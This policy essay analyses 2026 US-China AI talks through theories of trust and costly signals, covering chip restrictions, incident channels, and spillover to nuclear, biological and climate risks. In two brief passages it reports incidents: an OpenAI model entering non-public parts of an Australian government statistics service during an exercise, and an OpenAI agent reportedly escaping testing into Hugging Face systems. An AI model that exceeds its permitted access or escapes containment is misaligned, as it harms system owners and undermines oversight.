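The nuclear statement is the most specific of these commitments. It rules out something a government might want, since a state with a small arsenal might wish to automate its retaliation for fear that a first strike would kill its commanders. But a benign state that feared attack would want this for the same reason as a hostile one, so a rival can learn little from the promise about which kind of state made it.

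The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is vaguer than it sounds. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and his drones then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the last version but violate the first. Neither government has published a text showing which version they agreed on.

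Both governments also have self-interested reasons to talk. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on stability in May as an attempt to buy time and hold off new tariffs and export controls. Yoder would expect a rising state to behave this way whatever its aims. On the American side, Bessent said that the United States could hold the talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators instead thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

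The incident channel is the most promising step, but only if the governments use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said who would staff it, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. It also described a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, during an internal exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. Officials in Washington could reasonably disagree about whether to tell Beijing about such an incident.

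China has also ignored a crisis line before. When US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the call. A government's agreement to set up a crisis line therefore reveals much less about it than whether it answers during a crisis.

### The easiest agreement

After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The two governments' interests overlap most here, because a criminal could use a model built in either country to attack both. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the newest American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same.

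Because the interest is shared, cooperation on it reveals little about motives. Suppose one government learns that a gang has obtained a model capable of breaking into banks in both countries. It loses 1 by warning the other government, because the warning reveals something about its intelligence methods, but the warning helps stop an attack that would do 3 in damage to its own economy. A benign government therefore gains 2 by sending the warning. A hostile government gains only 1, because it also gives up the 1 it would have gained from its rival's losses. Both kinds of government send the warning, so the one that receives it learns nothing about which kind sent it.

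The result changes if the gang mainly threatens the other country. Suppose the government that discovers the attack would lose only 1.5 from it. A benign government still gains 0.5 by sending the warning, but a hostile one would now lose 0.5 by sending it, so it keeps quiet. Beijing would therefore learn more about American motives from an American warning about an attack aimed at Chinese hospitals than from one about an attack aimed at everybody.

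Failing to cooperate on an easy issue can be very informative. Suppose a benign government would pass on a warning about a shared threat 95% of the time and a hostile one 80% of the time. A rival that starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance the other government is benign should raise that estimate only to 37% after getting the warning, but should lower it to 11% on discovering that the other side had kept quiet. An agreement on non-state actors could therefore harm relations between the two countries more by failing than it would help them by succeeding.

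Such an agreement is worth having even if it doesn't build trust, because stopping a terrorist from building a pathogen is valuable in itself.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the AI governance research organization GovAI, asked two groups of experts which topics the talks should cover. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other consisted of six participants in unofficial expert talks, known as Track II, or in AI safety work. Each expert gave each of twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how likely government talks were to make real progress on it and one for how important it was for reducing serious risks from AI.

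The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress. These were nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, four topics ranked highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; safeguards against the biological misuse of models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He notes that the two governments' interests generally align on the first three.

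Kimmel polled thirteen people from his own professional network and referrals from it, so the results reveal little about how experts in general see the talks. Seven were former officials, and if one of them had given a rating of 5 instead of 2, that group's average would have risen by about 0.4. Kimmel also polled no former Chinese officials, who might have rated the topics differently. The gap between his two groups is still plausible, since the former officials had watched agreements with China fail and the Track II participants had mostly dealt with fellow experts.

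Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with low-stakes information sharing and builds toward closer technical and political cooperation. This resembles Kydd's advice to start small, but the first step may be too small to reveal anything. If the group exchanged only information that neither side minded giving away, the officials involved would get useful practice, but neither government would learn whether it could trust the other with more.

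### The chip restrictions

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions extend to chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Unlike the agreements, the restrictions affect China immediately.

A peaceable United States that feared Chinese AI might well impose these restrictions, but so would one that wanted to keep China weak. Suppose Chinese officials think a peaceable United States would impose them 60% of the time and a hostile one 90% of the time. If they initially see a one-in-three chance that the United States is peaceable, the restrictions should lower it to one in four. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers close to them, the restrictions reduce Beijing's trust by more than a promise of undefined guardrails could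 have raised it.

The timing makes the evidence more ambiguous. An American government trying to lull China would probably have waited until after the summit. By acting just before it, the administration was open about how hard it meant to compete, which is some reason to take its other statements at face value.

Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition and would survive it. He was asking, in effect, for a separate reputation on safety, like the one the Soviet navy had for good conduct at sea. But chips and AI safety are more closely linked than naval maneuvers and the Soviet war in Afghanistan were, because the same chips train the models whose risks the two governments want to discuss. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, as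 summarized in AI Safety in China, says China would not accept being brought under risk-assessment rules that the United States had defined alone. Chinese officials who already suspect that "safety" is a pretext for holding China back will tend to see new chip restrictions as confirmation.

Both countries are hedging, which counts against a trusting relationship under Keating and Ruzicka's test. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license but had ordered few, because it was building its own chip industry. He described the American goal as reducing risk without cutting economic ties.

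Lifting the chip restrictions would be a costly signal of American goodwill, but the risk involved shows why offensive realists doubt that such signals are practical. If China turned out to be hostile, the United States could not take back the models China had trained on those chips. Few American officials would run that risk to learn what China wants.

### What a costly signal would look like

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They gave examples of each of the four kinds of cost that Quek distinguished. The examples include signals by companies as well as governments, and some would work better than others between Washington and Beijing.

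| Kind of cost | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* | Difficulty between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public policy statements, or promises to test AI models | The public rarely punishes a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival |
| Sunk | Licensing rules, or facilities for testing models | A hostile state also wants its own models to work safely |
| Installment | Continuing verification, or accounting for the AI chips in data centers | It may expose each side's capabilities to the other |
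| Reducible | Research into models whose workings people can understand | The research pays off for a hostile state too |

Continuing verification looks like the most informative of these for a rival. A state secretly training a dangerous military model would find it harder than a benign state to accept a rule that both governments regularly account for their largest collections of AI chips. But a benign state also has secrets, and would worry about helping a hostile rival find its data centers.

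Some newer proposals are much larger. Kimmel describes one called Plan A, in which each country would declare its computing power and training of new AI models would pause by 2029. He doubts China would accept, because it may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise. It has also avoided nuclear arms talks while its arsenal is smaller than America's. A pause would leave China behind in AI, so even a benign China would have good reason to refuse, and the United States would learn little from the refusal. But by offering a pause, the United States would give up a chance to extend its lead, which a country bent on dominance would be reluctant to do. Willingness to make the same agreement can therefore be stronger evidence of good intentions from one side than from the other.

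Reporting incidents is a more modest step. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three possible directions for the November talks. The governments would first work out what counts as a serious risk. They would then decide which incidents each had to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what would happen if one failed to. Third, the account wanted AI governance to become part of wider exchanges that would give other countries a say. Required reporting would be a costly signal, because a government would have to admit to its rival that one of its own models had escaped or malfunctioned.

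A single report of a serious AI accident could raise trust considerably. Suppose a benign government would report such an accident with one of its own models 60% of the time and a hostile one 15% of the time. A rival whose trust started at 1/3 should double it to 2/3 after the first report. The reporting government would lose some secrecy and prestige but not its ability to defend itself, so even governments that trust each other very little should be able to take this step.

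Washington's agenda for the November talks included checks on advanced models before their release, according to Bessent. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules would make AI safer, but even a hostile state has reason to test its models, because it wants them to obey. Letting the other side's experts see the results would reveal more about a state's intentions. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would be safe but would probably do little to change how the two sides see each other.

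The American position makes a strong signal on AI unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Binding limits would be among the most informative signals, but Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

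### Trump and Xi

The meetings between Trump and Xi look more encouraging from the relational side. The Shenzhen meeting was their third in 2026, and Collins, and Holmes and Wheeler, would expect repeated meetings to sustain a bond. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He was returning a courtesy, since Trump had received him the same way in September. The two hugged briefly at the foot of the aircraft stairs. Trump called Xi "my friend" and spoke of a "very special relationship," and Xi told Trump that his efforts would go down in history.

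The two sides describe the relationship differently. Bessent told a dinner in New York on November 11 that the presidents had built a great friendship (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026)). Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention friendship, but it discusses at length a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," which concerns how the two countries stand toward each other. Chinese officials present the AI talks as part of that relationship. In September the foreign ministry said that talking to the United States about AI would help to build it (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). An American official who hears only Trump's version may overestimate how much Xi's warmth has to do with Trump.

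Neither president has publicly described the AI competition as driven by fear on both sides, the shared focus that Holmes and Wheeler's model requires. Scholars have come closest. Cai observes that the harder each country seeks security through a lead in AI, the less secure both may become. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Bessent has said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, but he has not said that China has anything to fear from the United States.

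The chip restrictions test the bond as well as American motives. If Trump had come to want China's security for its own sake, we would not expect his government to tighten them three days before he saw Xi. But Xi still went to the airport. Kimmel points out that China cut off talks after earlier shocks, such as the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. Bessent said the two presidents also did not discuss the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had just resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. A personal bond could explain the calm, but so could the tariff truce, which both governments wanted to extend.

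The trust between the presidents would also have to reach the people who discuss AI. Diplomats and science officials ran the 2024 talks in Geneva. Trade negotiators took over in 2026 because, according to researchers at Fudan University, they already met often and had a stable channel. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, have therefore discussed both tariffs and AI with each other. A relational theorist would count this as an advantage, since whatever trust they built over eight rounds of trade talks could help them with AI. But the change left the Geneva officials' experience of each other largely unused, and a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

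Researchers and former officials have had the longest continuous contact. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) reported that more than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, attended the 13th round of its talks on AI and security with American counterparts in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes work on sorting AI risks into tiers and on what each side means by "loss of control." Both subjects reappeared a year later among the suggestions for the official talks. The unofficial experts may have given the governments shared terms, even if they did not pass on their trust in one another.

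Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem," but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management was an attempt to prolong stability between the two countries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). For AI, that would require officials who stay in their jobs, meet on a schedule and have incidents to report to each other. So far the two governments have named neither the officials nor the incidents.

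## Could trust from AI talks help with nuclear, biological and climate risks?

The AI talks have so far produced very little trust that could carry over to other issues. The table below applies the earlier rule for linked issues to the AI events already discussed, using the same invented odds and starting trust on AI at 1/3 each time. The number in parentheses is how much more likely a rival is to be benign on the second issue if it is benign on AI.

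| Event | Trust on AI | Trust on a closely linked issue (0.4) | Trust on a loosely linked issue (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government warns its rival of a threat to both | +4 points | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| A government reports a serious accident with its own model | +33 points | +13 | +3 |
| The United States tightens chip restrictions | −8 points | −3 | −1 |

Only the accident report would make much difference to another issue, and neither government has announced one.

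### Nuclear weapons

AI and nuclear weapons are probably closely linked, because fear of falling behind drives policy on both. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity and will not negotiate limits while it is behind, and he sees this as a better guide to the AI race than the history of arms control. Some American officials see similar stakes. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

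When two issues are closely linked, distrust spreads between them as easily as trust. If Beijing concludes from the chip restrictions that Washington wants lasting superiority, it has reason to expect the same aim in missile talks.

Satellites can count missile silos, and American and Russian inspectors checked warheads under New START, but China has never let foreign inspectors check its nuclear arsenal. The AI talks have touched on the role of AI in nuclear decisions, which is even harder to inspect. Satellites can't show whether software is advising a commander, and a government that let its rival examine the software might show it how to attack the system. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how even the broader Shenzhen understanding on military AI would work.

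In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides break nuclear operations into steps, from deployment to the decision to fire, and look for red lines both could accept. He also wants them to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle of human control. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States in 2022, but Russia did not, so its agreement would matter most.

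Trump and Xi had a chance to bring Russia in when they met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The three presidents declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same vow in 1985. The five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so it is close to cheap talk. At the meeting, Trump raised the idea of cutting nuclear arsenals, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026), but the declaration commits the three countries only to talks.

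A bond between Trump and Xi could in principle extend to nuclear weapons, since presidents personally make the largest decisions about them. But the new nuclear dialogue also includes Putin, who has no part in the AI talks. Trust in the sense of an estimate of the other state's motives could also extend to nuclear weapons, though it would take something like an accident report to raise it noticeably.

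### Biological risks

The AI talks already cover one biological danger, that terrorists or criminals will use a model to help make a pathogen. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls biological misuse and cyberattacks the logical places to start. Both governments want to prevent biological misuse, so they can cooperate on it without trust built in other areas.

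It is harder to tell whether each government's own laboratories are safe and peaceful. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It also permits work on dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same experiment could be legal or illegal depending on the government's purpose.

Agreements that depend on intent have a poor record between the United States and China. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent. The two governments have quarreled since 2020 over the origin of Covid-19, and China never gave international investigators all the early data they asked for.

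Talks about AI models would barely address laboratory security. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants the United States and China to compare how they test models for extreme risks, but not to share the specialized biological knowledge they feed into them, because sharing it could increase the danger. He adds that countries would have to improve physical security at biological laboratories worldwide. Trade negotiators are also unlikely to discuss this work.

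A personal bond between leaders might help with one step, inviting the other side's scientists into a high-security laboratory. The visit would also be a costly signal, like Alfonsín's tour of Pilcaniyeu for Sarney.

### Climate change

Emissions are the easiest of the three risks to check. Governments can compare fuel statistics with trade records, and satellites can detect large methane leaks. The hard part is that each country is tempted to leave the cuts to the other, and trust does not remove that temptation.

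Trump's government doesn't currently want emissions cuts. He took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, and ABC News reported that, according to the White House, China agreed in September to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. In Shenzhen the three presidents promised to produce more refined petroleum. The list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes nothing on climate or biological risks.

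A country's conduct on AI is also weak evidence about its willingness to pay for cleaner energy. If the link is 0.1, even being certain of a rival's goodwill on AI would raise trust on climate by only about 7 points from the same starting level. Sun suggests that the two countries use AI together to forecast disasters and extreme weather, which would be useful but would not show whether either was willing to bear the cost of cutting emissions.

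John Kerry, Joe Biden's climate envoy, and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had something like a bond of their own in the climate talks. They had dealt with each other for years and were on friendly terms, but both had left their posts by the spring of 2024.

### Signs that cooperation is spreading

The best argument that trust from AI talks could carry over to other risks begins with the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. Discussing AI had given the two governments a way to make a statement about nuclear weapons while their arms control talks were suspended.

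In September 2026 the two governments announced the AI dialogue, the incident channel and a plan for their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." Defense officials met in Washington on November 2–3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military. Two weeks later, officers from both countries held annual talks on safety at sea and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

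Trust from the AI talks is unlikely to have caused any of this, given the timing. Negotiators had held their first AI session of 2026 only days before the September summit. The November meeting in Washington was the working group's fourth, and the maritime talks go back to 1998. Neither Carras nor Wang leads the AI talks.

Better relations between the two presidents probably helped both sets of talks, as better relations between US and Soviet leaders had helped space and naval cooperation in 1972. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), China's defense ministry says the officers discussed how to carry out the consensus their presidents had reached. A relational theorist could see this as the presidents' bond extending to their officers, but the officers may also have met because their presidents told them to.

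### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded by suspending the climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. Kerry's relationship with Xie did not prevent this, although neither man had anything to do with Pelosi's trip. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. The main military talks stayed suspended for another year, until the two presidents met in California.

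Lloyd Austin's call about the Chinese balloon went unanswered after an American fighter shot it down in February 2023. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the older Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. The line Austin used, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too long for a fast-moving AI accident.

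An unanswered hotline call may be weaker evidence of hostility than it seems. A Chinese commentary on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, argues that Washington emphasizes managing crises after they start because this excuses its provocations, while Beijing wants Washington not to provoke crises in the first place. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent conflicts, says the hotlines and defense talks have helped keep relations stable, but that the two countries have unequal interests in reducing risk.

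Suppose a benign China with this view would ignore such a call 60% of the time, and a hostile one 80% of the time. If the American government had thought there was a 33% chance that China was benign, an ignored call should lower its estimate only to 27%. But the government should become much less confident that anyone will answer the next call, whatever China's motives are.

The 2022 suspension looks like punishment rather than a sign of distrust, since Pelosi's visit gave China no new reason to doubt American emissions figures. This weakens the case for transfer, because if China suspends talks to punish unrelated acts, good conduct in those talks cannot protect them. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September summit left Taiwan unresolved, so China could suspend talks again. Tying the AI incident channel to military hotlines might make it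 easier to lose both at once. However, the chip restrictions of November 2026 did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later.

### Cooperation that needs no broad trust

Some writers in both countries think the AI talks should not depend on trust. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that government experts regularly exchange what they know about testing models and reducing risks, without trading safety measures for concessions. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

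One proposed model is the 2024 nuclear statement. Each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and negotiators settled only when and how to announce it. The statement is the best evidence that trust from AI talks can help with other risks, but it is weakened because neither side had to rely on the statement, so it required little trust from those talks.

Parallel action works for testing AI models for biological misuse, but a pause in training new models requires trust or inspection. Suppose that testing costs a government 1 unit and prevents 2 units of damage at home, whatever its rival does. The government will test even if it is sure that its rival won't. Now suppose that a pause costs 3 units and brings a benefit of 5, but only if both countries pause. A government would then need to be at least 60% sure that its rival will pause too.

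Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, describes the aim of limited cooperation as "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation." Xiao also writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually produce trust, while Chinese diplomats more often regard trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing may think an American proposal to build trust through inspections gets the order wrong, and Chinese officials may find it natural to suspend talks when the wider relationship worsens.

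The argument holds for exchanging information but not for limits on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and release restrictions until a gradual process has restored "a minimum level of trust." In a September article, Xiao also says that meaningful progress will probably require some mutual confidence, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the month the next AI session was due.

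Even an exchange of information needs an agreed purpose. At Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted export controls lifted. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason to talk to a rival they don't trust, but it may also make Beijing cautious about what it reveals.

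People can sometimes cooperate without any agreement between governments. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Nobody had to trust Beijing, because anyone could download and run the model.

Cooperation of this kind builds little trust that could carry over to other issues. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* recommends dividing large disputes into smaller ones, partly because this helps to build trust. In Kydd's model, the smaller agreements would build trust only if they required a hostile state to give up something it valued.

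### Incident channels, shared terms and testing

Working methods have spread between issues and countries more easily than trust has. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, reports that Washington and Moscow used their crisis hotline dozens of times and that it inspired similar lines between other rivals. The United States and China announced a presidential phone link in April 1998, but they didn't adopt the habit of answering, and calls went unanswered in 1999 and 2001.

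Regular meetings may be easier to copy than hotlines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing AI dialogue informed by the 1998 U.S.-China maritime agreement, which borrowed from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks were suspended in 2022, but officers from the two countries are meeting again.

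An AI incident channel could serve as a template for channels that handle nuclear and biological accidents. Xiao suggests starting the AI channel with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. A similar list for missile warning centers or disease laboratories would reveal few secrets. Officials who had used the AI channel would recognize the procedure, and that kind of resemblance helped cooperation carry over in Camerer and Knez's experiment.

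Shared vocabulary is less promising. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable," he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as much as protecting users. Agreed definitions would help, but the nuclear field already has some. China led the work on a joint glossary that the five recognized nuclear powers published in 2015. China has since more than doubled its arsenal and still accepts no limits on it.

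Sharing testing methods could help with biological risks because each side can check the results itself instead of relying on the other's word. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent has said the AI dialogue will share such methods. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab ran its own evaluations for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Nuclear command systems are too secret for this kind of checking. Climate scientists have compared emissions measurements for decades, so they don't need the AI talks to do it.

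### What to watch before and after January 2029

Each view of trust implies something different about the rest of Trump's term and the first year or so of the next presidency.

| View | By January 2029 | Under the next president | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is an estimate of motives | Nuclear and biological talks move only after a costly step on AI, such as an accident report | Officials keep the trust that the record supports | China accepts nuclear limits after friendly summits alone |
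| Trust is a bond between leaders | Progress on what Trump and Xi handle themselves, and quick recovery from quarrels | Talks slow until the new president has met Xi several times | Talks continue at the same pace although the new president hasn't met Xi |
| Trust is a general disposition | Policy follows the outlook of the people in office | A more trusting president cooperates on several issues at once, before China's conduct changes | Presidents with very different outlooks make the same agreements |
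| Narrow cooperation needs no broad trust | AI and maritime meetings happen on schedule but do not lead to nuclear limits or emissions cuts | The same groups meet with new members | Useful meetings lapse with no quarrel to explain it |
| Talks are hostage to the wider relationship | A crisis over Taiwan closes the AI channel along with the military ones | Talks restart only when relations improve generally | Beijing answers an AI alert during such a crisis |

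Climate talks will be a poor test in 2029 of whether trust from AI talks carries over to other issues. A president who wanted emissions cuts might reopen climate talks within months, but that would reflect a change in American policy, not trust gained from AI talks. The nuclear dialogue is a better test, particularly if China takes a step it has so far refused, such as declaring how many warheads it has.

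Past changes of president give mixed evidence on whether cooperation depends on who is in office. The official AI talks held under Biden did not resume until well into Trump's second year, though Biden's government had also gone eight months without a second session. The maritime agreement has survived every change of president since 1998. Bessent said in November 2026 that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). If he is right, the AI dialogue should falter when Trump leaves. If officials hold the scheduled meetings in the spring of 2029, before the new president has met Xi, something other than a bond between leaders must be keeping the talks going.
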